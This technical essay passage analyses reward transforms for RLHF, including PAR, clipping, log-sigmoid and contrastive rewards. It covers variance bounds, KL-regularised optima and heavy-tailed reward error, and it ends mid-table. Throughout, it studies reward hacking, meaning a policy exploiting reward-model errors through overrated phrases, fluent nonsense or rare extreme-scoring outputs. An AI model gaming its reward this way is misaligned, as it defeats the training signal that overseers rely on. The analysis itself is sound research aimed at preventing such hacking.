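Several other transforms are in use, and some are unbounded. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) only subtracts the mean reference reward. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of a sigmoid. Fu and colleagues compare PAR with both transforms and with simpler ways of capping or rescaling the score. In the table, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the proxy reward, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are its running minimum and maximum, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{.85}$ is the 85th percentile of the reference rewards for the prompt.

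| Transform | Reward that PPO receives | Bounded? | Do the bounds move during training? | Where it is steepest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ | Above only | No | Everywhere below $c$, with slope 1 |
| Running clip | $\text{clip}(r,\ \mu-s,\ \mu+s)$ | Yes, at any given moment | Yes | Everywhere between the limits, with slope 1 |
| Min-max scaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | Yes, 0 to 1 | The output range is fixed, but the scores that map to 0 and 1 move | Same slope everywhere, falling as the range widens |
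| Mean–standard-deviation scaling | $(r-\mu)/s$ | No | No bounds | Same slope everywhere, $1/s$ |
| Contrastive reward | $r-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m r_{\text{ref}}^m$ | No | No bounds | Same slope everywhere, 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{.85})$ | Above only, at 0 | No | Far below the reference, where the slope approaches 1 |
| PAR, one reference | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | Yes, 0 to 1 | No | At the reference, with slope 0.25 |

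The case for the running clip is weaker because its bounds move. Suppose the proxy reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the clip caps rewards at 3. If the policy then exploits a flaw in the reward model and raises its mean score to 10, with the same standard deviation, the cap rises to 11. The clip dampens sudden jumps but doesn't limit how much proxy reward the policy can eventually collect. It also gives the same response different rewards at different times, which shifts the critic's target.

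An outlier affects min-max scaling for longer. If past scores ranged from −2 to 6, scores of 2 and 4 become 0.5 and 0.75. One score of 14 then doubles the range, and the same two scores become 0.25 and 0.375. A running maximum never falls, so the outlier halves the difference between ordinary responses' rewards for the rest of the run, while the KL penalty does not shrink. PAR avoids both problems because its reference scores come from a frozen model.

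Meta's developers reportedly did the opposite with Llama 2 in 2023. They took a reward between 0 and 1, applied the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid, and then standardised the result, citing stability among their reasons. Since the logit of $\sigma(z)$ is $z$, applying it restores an unbounded score. The logit is steepest near 0 and 1, so an increase from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score by as much as one from 0.5 to 0.91. The stability presumably came from the standardisation, which sets the scale of the scores but puts no fixed limit on extreme ones.

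Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from what they wanted the final policy to be, and variance played no part in the argument. They call a response good if it would be preferred to a reference response, and they want a policy that reweights the reference model by the probability of being good:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

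A known result gives the policy that maximises expected reward $u$ minus $\beta$ times the KL distance:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The two agree if $u = \log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, which equals $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ under the Bradley–Terry model. The reference defines what counts as good. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of reward, estimated from 64 responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that".

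The same formula shows how differently the transforms treat extreme scores. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the raw reward makes the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's ten times what it was under the reference model. The log-sigmoid multiplies this ratio by only 1.01, and PAR by nearly the same factor, $e^{0.009}$. For two poor responses that would win 0.1% and 1% of the time, the raw reward and the log-sigmoid both favour the better one by a factor of ten, but PAR favours it by only 1.01. The log-sigmoid therefore keeps pushing the policy away from very bad responses, whereas PAR hardly distinguishes between them.

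All these factors depend on the KL coefficient $\beta$, because the formula raises them to the power $1/\beta$. With Fu and colleagues' value of $\beta = 0.005$, PAR's factor of 1.01 becomes about 6. A bounded reward with a very light KL penalty can still allow a large shift towards responses that the reward model barely distinguishes from others.

### Four scores

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, which score 1, 2, 3 and 14, and the reference reward is 2. As before, each response is a single choice, the KL penalty is left out, and the critic predicts the same return for all four. The mean score is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.24, so the normalised advantages are

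$$\frac{1-5}{5.24},\ \frac{2-5}{5.24},\ \frac{3-5}{5.24},\ \frac{14-5}{5.24} \;\approx\; -0.76,\ -0.57,\ -0.38,\ 1.72.$$

The response that scored 3 beat the reference, but PPO makes it less likely because the score of 14 raises the mean above 3. PAR turns the scores into 0.269, 0.5, 0.731 and 0.999994, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.271. The normalised advantages become −1.31, −0.46, 0.39 and 1.38, so PPO now makes the response that scored 3 more likely.

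The same calculation works for the other transforms. For the running clip, we assume that earlier batches had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. For comparison, the log-sigmoid uses the same reference reward of 2, although Wang and colleagues would set it higher. The last row uses a steeper sigmoid, $\sigma(3z)$, one of several alternatives that Fu and colleagues considered.

| Transform | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 14 |
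|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, mean–standard-deviation, min-max or contrastive | −0.76 | −0.57 | −0.38 | 1.72 |
| Fixed ceiling at 5 | −1.18 | −0.51 | 0.17 | 1.52 |
| Running clip, from 1 to 3 | −1.51 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.50 | −0.23 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| PAR | −1.31 | −0.46 | 0.39 | 1.38 |
| Steeper sigmoid, $\sigma(3z)$ | −1.49 | −0.32 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Four options in the table share a row because normalisation cancels any shift or positive rescaling of the reward, except for the effects on the critic and the KL penalty described earlier. Fu and colleagues prove the same for GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic and standardises the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The contrastive reward would also give different results if the four responses came from prompts with different reference rewards.

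Here PAR restores the distinction between the ordinary responses, widening the gap between the advantages of those that scored 1 and 3 from 0.38 to 1.70. However, the response that scored 14 still has the largest advantage, at about four fifths of its previous size. PAR limits the effect of an extreme score whether or not the score is accurate, so if the 14 is a mistake by the reward model, PPO still pushes the policy hardest towards the response that received it.

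Normalisation makes the variance of the four advantages exactly 1 in every row. In an implementation that normalises advantages, bounded rewards therefore change how much each response contributes to the variance, but not the total, so the usual description of them as lowering variance is slightly misleading about the policy update. Without a transform, the highest-scoring response accounts for 74% of the sum of the squared advantages, close to the maximum of 75% for one response in four. Under PAR it accounts for 48%.

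Before normalisation the variance does fall, from 27.5 to 0.074, and that matters to the critic, which PPO trains on returns that nobody has normalised. Part of this reduction is guaranteed. The variance of any quantity $Z$ is half the mean squared difference between two independent draws $Z$ and $Z'$. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so it shrinks every difference at least fourfold, and

$$\text{Var}\big(\sigma(Z)\big) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(Z)-\sigma(Z'))^2\big] \le \tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z-Z')^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{16}\,\text{Var}(Z).$$

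But dividing every score by 4 would also cut the variance by a factor of 16, to 1.7 in the example, without shrinking outliers any more than other scores. The remaining reduction, by a factor of about 23, comes from the shape of the sigmoid, which compresses the distance from 3 to 14 far more than the distance from 1 to 3.

The sigmoid's shape also changes the critic's loss in a way that does not depend on scale. In the earlier batch of 32 responses, the return of 14 supplied about 80% of the loss, and the other returns were 2 or 4. If PAR is applied with a reference reward of 3 and the critic predicts 0.5, the ordinary errors are 0.23 and the extreme one is 0.5, so the extreme response supplies about 13% of the loss. Other things equal, its effect on the critic's weights is about twice that of an ordinary response, compared with 11 times before. This supports Fu and colleagues' account of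 the critic better than the size of the rewards does, but it depends on there being outliers to compress. If the scores were all between 1 and 3, the sigmoid would be nearly linear over that range and would do little more than rescale them.

### The bound on return variance

In the January version of their paper, Fu and colleagues give two theorems in support of PAR. One concerns the variance of the return $G_t$. It assumes that every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1 and that the discount factor $\gamma$ is less than 1, and it concludes that

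$$\text{Var}(G_t) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof has two steps. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, then the return cannot exceed the sum of the discounts:

$$|G_t| \le \sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^k|r_{t+k}| \le \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The return therefore lies in an interval of width $2/(1-\gamma)$. Popoviciu's inequality limits the variance of any quantity $X$ that lies between $a$ and $b$. The variance is the smallest possible mean squared distance from a fixed point, so it is at most the mean squared distance from the midpoint, and no value is more than half the width away:

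$$\text{Var}(X) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(X-\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)^2\Big] \le \frac{(b-a)^2}{4}.$$

Putting in the width of $2/(1-\gamma)$ gives the theorem. (The paper prints Popoviciu's inequality with the squared width in the denominator, but then applies it correctly.)

The theorem is valid but very weak at the settings used for language models. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the value in the later version of the paper, the variance bound is 1,000,000, which allows a standard deviation of 1,000. With $\gamma = 1$, the value listed in the January version, the theorem gives no bound. Finite response length limits the sum to at most 300 for a 300-token response, but the variance bound is then still 90,000.

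The bound is so loose because the proof allows for a reward of 1 or −1 at every token. In RLHF, the transformed proxy reward arrives only once, at the end. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the return is $\gamma^{T-t}\,r_{\text{RL}}$ with $r_{\text{RL}}$ between 0 and 1, so Popoviciu's inequality gives

$$\text{Var}(G_t) \le \frac{\gamma^{2(T-t)}}{4} \le \frac14.$$

This holds at $\gamma = 1$ and for responses of any length. The variance reaches 1/4 only if half the responses earn 0 and the other half earn 1.

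The KL penalty complicates matters, because its log ratios have no fixed limit. Fu and colleagues assume a coefficient small enough to keep every per-token reward below 1 in size. On the last token, however, a transformed reward near 1 leaves almost no room. If the policy makes that token less likely than the reference model does, the penalty becomes a small bonus and can take the total above 1. A bound that allows for this is easy to write down. Let $L$ be the sum of the log ratios from token $t$ to the end. The standard deviation of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard deviations, so at $\gamma = 1$,

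$$\text{SD}(G_t) \le \frac12 + \beta\,\text{SD}(L).$$

With $\beta = 0.005$ and a standard deviation of 20 in $L$, the return's standard deviation is at most 0.6 and its variance at most 0.36. The penalty adds little to the variance while the log ratios stay moderate, but if the policy's text diverges far from the reference model's, the return can vary widely even though $r_{\text{RL}}$ is bounded.

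Fu and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the smaller and steadier critic loss under PAR. The limit of 1/4 can explain a small loss, though a ceiling of a million could not. A critic that always predicted the mean return would have an expected loss equal to the variance of the return, and a useful critic should do better. But the limit explains only the size of the loss, which depends on the scale of the rewards.

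Bounding the rewards does not necessarily change their normalised advantages. Min-max scaling puts every reward between 0 and 1, as PAR does, so it meets the theorem's condition and the limit of 1/4 applies. Yet in the four-score example, it gives the same normalised advantages as the raw reward, and the response that scored 3 is still discouraged. The fixed ceiling corrects the sign of that response's advantage, even though it has no lower limit and so is not covered by the theorem. Any benefit of PAR over rescaling must therefore come from the shape of its function, and the theorem depends only on the function's range.

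### The minimum-variance theorem

The other theorem in the January version is meant to justify the sigmoid in particular. It assumes that PPO receives a win or loss from a simulated judge instead of the preference probability itself. The judge compares each response with the reference response and returns $B = 1$ if the new response wins and $B = 0$ if it loses. The probability of winning is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the centred reward. The basic policy gradient estimate, REINFORCE, is then $u\,B$, where $u = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is again the direction that makes the response more likely.

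Fu and colleagues compare this with every estimate of the form $u\,\tilde r$, where $\tilde r$ may be random but must have the right average for each response:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid x,y] = \sigma(z).$$

The theorem states that $\tilde r = \sigma(z)$ gives the lowest variance in this class and that no other choice does as well. The proof splits the variance into two parts, one from the choice of prompt and response and one from any randomness left over once these are fixed:

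$$\text{Var}(u\,\tilde r) = \text{Var}\big(u\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid x,y]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|u\|^2\,\text{Var}(\tilde r\mid x,y)\big].$$

The first part is the same for every member of the class, because the condition fixes the average of $\tilde r$ at $\sigma(z)$. The second part is never negative. It is zero only if $\tilde r$ has no randomness of its own wherever $u$ is nonzero, which means $\tilde r$ equals $\sigma(z)$ there.

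Suppose the new response has a 70% chance of winning. The simulated judge's verdict on that response has a variance of $0.7\times0.3 = 0.21$, while using 0.7 itself as the reward adds no variance. The theorem therefore shows that a probability is a less noisy reward than a coin flip with that probability. Ordinary PPO uses the raw score and involves no such coin flip, so PAR doesn't remove any noise of this kind from it.

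The condition on the average also excludes every transform worth comparing with the sigmoid, including the raw reward, the fixed ceiling and the log-sigmoid, because their averages differ from $\sigma(z)$. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the sigmoid. The same argument shows that any function $f(z)$ has the lowest variance among random rewards whose average is $f(z)$, so the raw reward is also optimal compared with noisy versions of itself.

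Without the condition, a transform that gives every response a reward of 0 would minimise the variance of the gradient, but the policy would learn nothing. A useful comparison of transforms must weigh the noise against the information that the reward preserves about which responses are better, and the theorem does not measure that information.

In the four-score example, the steeper sigmoid's rewards have a variance of 0.149, about twice that of PAR, so it is worse by raw variance. But it gives the responses that scored 3 and 14 nearly equal advantages, so it limits the influence of the extreme score more effectively. Fu and colleagues also considered the hyperbolic tangent, which is a linear transform of another steep sigmoid, because $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z)-1$. After normalisation the two should give the same policy update if the KL coefficient and the critic are rescaled to match. Neither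 theorem helps choose among these curves. The later version of the paper omits the minimum-variance theorem, keeps the bound on returns, and leaves open how quickly the reward should rise and level off.

### The noise in the reference

Splitting the variance is useful in PAR, although Fu and colleagues do not apply it this way. Their theorem treats the reference response as fixed, but in practice the reference model samples it, so PAR's reward for a given response is random. Averaging the rewards over more references reduces this noise without changing the expected reward. Suppose reference rewards for a prompt are equally likely to be 0 or 4, and the new response scores 2. With one reference, its PAR reward is either 0.88 or 0.12, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.145. With ten independent references, the mean is still 0.5 but the variance falls to 0.0145.

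This noise also affects contrastive rewards, for which Shen and colleagues claim variance reduction. One of their two arguments is that the reference reward acts like a baseline, since it does not depend on the new response. This is correct in principle, but the gain depends on where the variance comes from. Let $v$ be the variance of scores among the reference model's responses to one prompt, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every prompt. Let $w$ be the variance of the mean score across prompts. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so

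$$\text{Var}(r) = v + w, \qquad \text{Var}\Big(r-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M r_{\text{ref}}^m\Big) = v\Big(1+\frac1M\Big).$$

Centring removes the variance between prompts, $w$, but adds the noise of the $M$ references, $v/M$, so it reduces the total variance only if $w$ exceeds $v/M$. With $v = 4$ and $w = 1$, the raw scores have a variance of 5. Centring with one reference raises it to 8, and centring with ten lowers it to 4.4.

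Shen and colleagues' other argument uses a simplified setting in which every reward is 0 or 1 and the reward model sometimes gets it wrong. If $c_0$ is the probability of scoring a bad response as good and $c_1$ is the probability of scoring a good one as bad, their formula for the expected contrastive reward contains the factor $1-c_0-c_1$. They reason that this factor reduces the reward's variance by scaling the reward down where the reward model is unreliable. But a smaller expected reward does not imply a smaller variance. If $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both 0.5, the factor is zero and each score is a fair coin flip. One score then has a variance of 0.25, and the difference between two independent scores has a variance of 0.5. Their PPO also divides rewards by a running standard deviation, which would cancel any uniform reduction in scale.

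PPO's critic takes the prompt as input, so once trained it can predict which prompts tend to receive high scores. PPO already subtracts this prediction, so a good critic removes much of $w$ without any centring. The critic does not receive the reference responses, however, so it cannot predict whether a prompt's reference happened to be strong. Compared with PPO with an accurate critic, the contrastive reward therefore adds noise of $v/M$ and removes little. It should help most early in training or on unfamiliar prompts, when the critic's predictions are poor. PAR adds the same kind of noise, but it has another reason to centre the reward, since without a reference the sigmoid would flatten the rewards for different prompts at arbitrary points.

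## Limits and costs of variance reduction in theory

Even with an exact gradient, PPO would still optimize the proxy reward, including its errors. Bounding the reward reduces variance, but it also removes some of the variation in reward that the policy learns from.

### Noise and systematic error

Write the proxy reward as $r = q + e$, where $q$ is true quality in the same units and $e$ is the reward model's error. The gradient that PPO tries to estimate splits in the same way:

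$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[q] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

A larger batch or a better baseline brings the estimate closer to this sum but changes neither term. If the reward model overrates a phrase, the second term pushes the policy to use that phrase more often.

A short expansion shows where noise does affect quality. Let $J$ be the average proxy reward, $Q$ the average true quality and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $Q$. For a step of size $\alpha$ along an unbiased estimate of $\nabla J$ with covariance $\Sigma$,

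$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{new}}] - Q \;\approx\; \alpha\,\nabla Q\cdot\nabla J + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\Big(\nabla J^{\top} H\,\nabla J + \text{tr}(H\Sigma)\Big).$$

In reward hacking, $\nabla Q\cdot\nabla J$ is negative, so raising the proxy reward lowers quality. The noise $\Sigma$ appears only in the last term, which shrinks with the square of the step size. Near a peak in quality the curvature is mostly negative, so noise does some harm. Removing it should help a little there, but doesn't change the first term, which drives hacking.

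Noise accumulates more slowly than a consistent push. Suppose each update moves the policy 1 unit towards a phrase the reward model overrates, and noise moves it another 10 units in either direction at random. After 100 updates, the push and the typical random displacement are both 100 units. After 10,000 updates, the push has reached 10,000 units and the typical random displacement only 1,000.

Reducing the noise could make reward hacking start earlier. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, and noise makes that size larger. If a weight's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, Adam moves the weight by about 0.1 of the learning rate per step on average. If the standard deviation falls to 1, Adam moves it by about 0.7, so the policy increases the proxy reward about seven times as fast in that direction, whether or not the reward model scores the change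 correctly.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) describe a similar contrast for verifiers, programs that check answers in fields such as mathematics. One study they cite found that random verifier errors of up to 20% left validation reward within a point of clean training, while another found that systematic errors could cause delays, plateaus or collapse.

Their own experiment is more useful here because it has no sampling noise. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, few enough to compute the policy gradient exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and some designated wrong ones. At the start, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average,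 which is not a clear change given the spread between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points, with an increase in all ten runs.

An exact gradient therefore did not stop the policy from learning the verifier's mistakes. The result depended on the step size and on whether the mistake recurred across prompts, as it would if a reward model overrated a phrase everywhere. This isn't quite reward hacking as defined here, because true accuracy still rose from 44% to 84% at the lower learning rate.

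Bounding the reward doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. With one fixed reference score per prompt, PAR is an increasing function of the proxy reward, so it ranks the responses to that prompt exactly as before. If the reward model scores fluent nonsense above a good answer, PAR does too. A reward model that picks the better response in 70% of pairs will still do so after the transform. The fixed ceiling can turn a wrong ranking into a tie but can't reverse the ranking.

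PAR can still change the ranking of whole policies, because a policy's reward is an average over its responses. Suppose one policy always scores 3, while another scores 14 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Their mean proxy rewards are 3 and 3.5, so ordinary PPO favours the second. With a reference reward of 2, their mean PAR rewards are 0.73 and 0.34, so PAR favours the first. PAR therefore discourages a policy from accepting low scores on most responses in exchange for a few extreme ones. This change in incentive would remain even if every gradient were exact.

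### The KL-regularised optimum

To see how well the KL penalty restrains the policy when the reward is bounded, one can work out the policy that training would reach with unlimited time and no restriction on what the network can represent. For a prompt $x$ and a reward $u(x,y)$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[u(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

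The optimum is the reweighted reference model given earlier, here with its normalising constant $Z(x)$ written out:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $u = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

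A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Its distance from the reference model is

$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u]}{\beta} - \log Z(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta},$$

because a reward between 0 and 1 makes the first term at most $1/\beta$ and makes $Z$ at least 1. With Fu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005, the limit is 200 nats, the unit of KL divergence for natural logarithms.

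PAR's limit is somewhat tighter. The reference model's responses beat one another half the time, so its average PAR reward is 0.5, with no penalty. The optimal policy must score at least 0.5 after its penalty, and since its reward can't exceed 1, its penalty can't exceed 0.5. This limits its KL divergence from the reference model to 100 nats.

Even a KL distance of 100 nats allows an enormous change in the policy. A policy that writes only responses from a set that the reference model produces once in a million attempts has a KL distance of $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. At $\beta = 0.005$ the penalty is 0.069, and raising the centred reward from 0 to 0.3 is enough to offset it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for the same change would be 1.38, which exceeds PAR's entire range, so the optimal policy would never make it. A bounded reward thus gives firm protection when the KL coefficient is large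 enough relative to the reward's range. At $\beta = 0.005$ the range alone protects very little, and most of the protection comes from the flattening of the reward curve, which slows training long before the policy could reach such distances.

The flattening does affect the optimum in one useful way. Li and colleagues emphasise that the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between any two responses with the same reward, and PAR gives nearly the same reward to all responses far above the reference. If one response has a centred reward of 6 and another scores higher, then even at $\beta = 0.005$ the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by at most $e^{(1-0.9975)/0.005}$, or about 1.6. If the reference model rarely writes nonsense, the optimal policy will rarely choose nonsense over an equally high-scoring sensible answer.

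However, the sensible answer may score lower than the nonsense. If their centred rewards are 2 and 6, the factor in favour of the nonsense is about 14 billion. Real training may also fail to approach the optimum. In the multiplication experiment, the odds between right and wrong accepted answers should have stayed constant at the optimum, but they changed, partly because training on one problem altered the weights the model used for the others.

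### Heavy-tailed errors

For some reward errors, no KL coefficient is large enough to reliably prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, a policy can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no improvement in quality.

The condition is that the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above $t$. The tail is heavy if, for every positive $a$, $\bar F(t)$ exceeds $e^{-at}$ once $t$ is large enough, which means the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential.

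The proof constructs a policy that imitates the reference model most of the time. It raises the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. These responses add at least $t\cdot c/t = c$ to the average reward. For large $t$, the KL distance is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)} \;<\; \frac{c}{t}\cdot at = ac.$$

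Since $a$ can be as small as one likes, the KL distance goes to zero as $t$ grows, while the reward gain stays at or above $c$, which can be any number.

If rewards under the reference model have the tail $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$, the model produces a response with reward above $t = 1{,}000$ one time in a million. A policy that produces such responses with probability $c/t$, where $c = 10$, does so 1% of the time. Its average reward is about 20 points higher, at a KL distance of 0.08 nats from the reference model. Raising $t$ to a million leaves the gain the same but reduces the KL distance to 0.00015 nats. With the light tail $e^{-t}$, the policy would gain about 10 points at a KL distance of about 10 nats for either threshold.

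Quality hardly changes under such a policy, because at least 99% of its responses look like the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues show that if true quality has a light tail, the policy's average quality must approach the reference model's as the KL distance between them goes to zero.

A reward between 0 and 1 rules this out. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, implies that for any such reward

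$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[u] \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The policy that gained 20 points of raw reward with a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats could gain less than 0.01 of a bounded reward. This argument doesn't depend on gradient variance, so it would hold even for a policy trained with exact gradients. It is probably the best theoretical reason to bound the reward.

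The bound has to apply to each response's reward, as it does in PAR. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded function of the *average* reward would still fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A few extreme responses could raise the average to where the function levels off, with almost no KL divergence, and the optimal policy would otherwise stay close to the initial one.

Bounding the reward limits the gain from any one overrated response, but the policy can still produce such responses often. Suppose the reference model uses a certain phrase in one response out of 10,000, and using it raises the PAR reward from 0.5 to 0.9. A policy that always uses the phrase has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.005$, the KL penalty is 0.046, much smaller than the 0.4 gain in reward. The incoherent or evasive responses that Fu and colleagues describe look more like this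 kind of hacking than like rare responses with extreme rewards.

It is also unclear whether real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, hence light-tailed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The best string found by an automated search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL distance of 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't exclude a heavy tail, but it found no sign that the catastrophic case arises in practice.

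The same paper has a more optimistic theorem for reward models with light-tailed error. If the error is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit, so reward hacking would never set in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that it does in practice, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

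In their example, selecting for high scores fails even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. For responses with quality between −1 and 1, the reward model's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and other responses have no error. The odds are then more than a million to one that a response scoring above 6 is a mediocre one with a large positive error. The average quality of such responses is about 0.4, and it approaches 1 as the threshold rises (the paper incorrectly gives the limit as 0). If the same error applied to every response, the average quality above 6 would be about 1.3 and would keep rising with the threshold.

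An increasing transform of the scores doesn't change which responses this selection favors, because it preserves their ranking. It can only weaken the incentive to select so strongly.

Bounding the reward can also introduce error. If true value is heavy-tailed, as with a trader's profits, training on a bounded reward makes the policy insensitive to the largest gains and losses. This problem seems less serious for a reward model trained on pairwise preferences, since its scores only represent the odds of winning a comparison.

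### The variance that training needs

A reward that never varies teaches the policy nothing, and the gradient formula shows that one that barely varies teaches it little. Because $u = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averages to zero, one can subtract the mean reward, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]\big\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R])\,u\big]\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{Var}(R)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\|u\|^2]}.$$

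The variance here is the spread of rewards among the policy's responses to one prompt. When this spread is small, the true gradient is small, however well PPO estimates it.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a statement about training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time that exact gradient ascent in very small steps needs to raise the average of some reward by $\gamma$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a starting policy $\pi_0$,

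$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big(r(x,y)\big)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $r$ is the reward used for training. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The small initial gradient isn't enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly once training starts. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well, which prevents that.

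The bound applies to the time needed to improve true quality as well as the proxy reward. It doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, which measures only whether it ranks responses correctly. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give the responses such similar rewards that training makes hardly any progress.

Razin and colleagues distinguish this reward variance from the variance of gradient estimates. One can be large while the other is zero. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, one earns 1 and the other 0, and the baseline is 0.5. For a single weight that controls the choice, the first response gives a gradient estimate of $0.5\times0.5 = 0.25$ and the second gives $(-0.5)\times(-0.5) = 0.25$. The reward variance is 0.25, the maximum possible, but the gradient estimate has no variance. Now suppose each response receives 0 or 1 at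 random, so that both average 0.5. The observed rewards vary just as much, but the true gradient is zero and every estimate is noise.

Larger batches, better critics and extra reference responses for PAR reduce noise without changing the expected reward differences. Flattening the reward also lowers variance, but it shrinks those differences.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with a simpler method related to PPO that has no critic. They used a strong existing reward model as a proxy for true quality. They compared five reward models, trained on different mixtures of response pairs, with a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's own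 responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true quality. Quality improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models improved quality more than training directly on the proxy for true quality.

These correlations come from six reward models, and the correlation with true quality fell to 0.41 when the team used a 1-billion-parameter policy. The low-variance reward is also limited evidence about PAR because of how the team built it. They multiplied the rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts and left the rest unchanged, which is close to discarding half the training data. PAR's sigmoid compresses the differences between high-scoring responses but keeps those between responses near the reference.

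High reward variance can also be harmful. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not improve by as much. In the main experiment, training with imperfect reward models also eventually stopped improving quality and could begin to reduce it. Higher reward variance speeds up optimization toward the reward model's scores, whether or not they reflect true quality. Lowering the variance might therefore delay reward hacking but also slow the improvement that comes before it.

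Multiplying all rewards by a constant does not fix low reward variance, because it increases the noise in the gradient estimates along with the signal. In preliminary runs, Razin and colleagues found that it did not change the trends.

### Saturation

PAR's variance falls as the policy improves, because its responses move onto the flatter part of the sigmoid. Each row of the table shows the same two-point increase in centred reward. The last column gives the extra KL distance at which the penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ would cancel the gain.

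| Centred reward | PAR reward | Gain | KL distance that cancels the gain |
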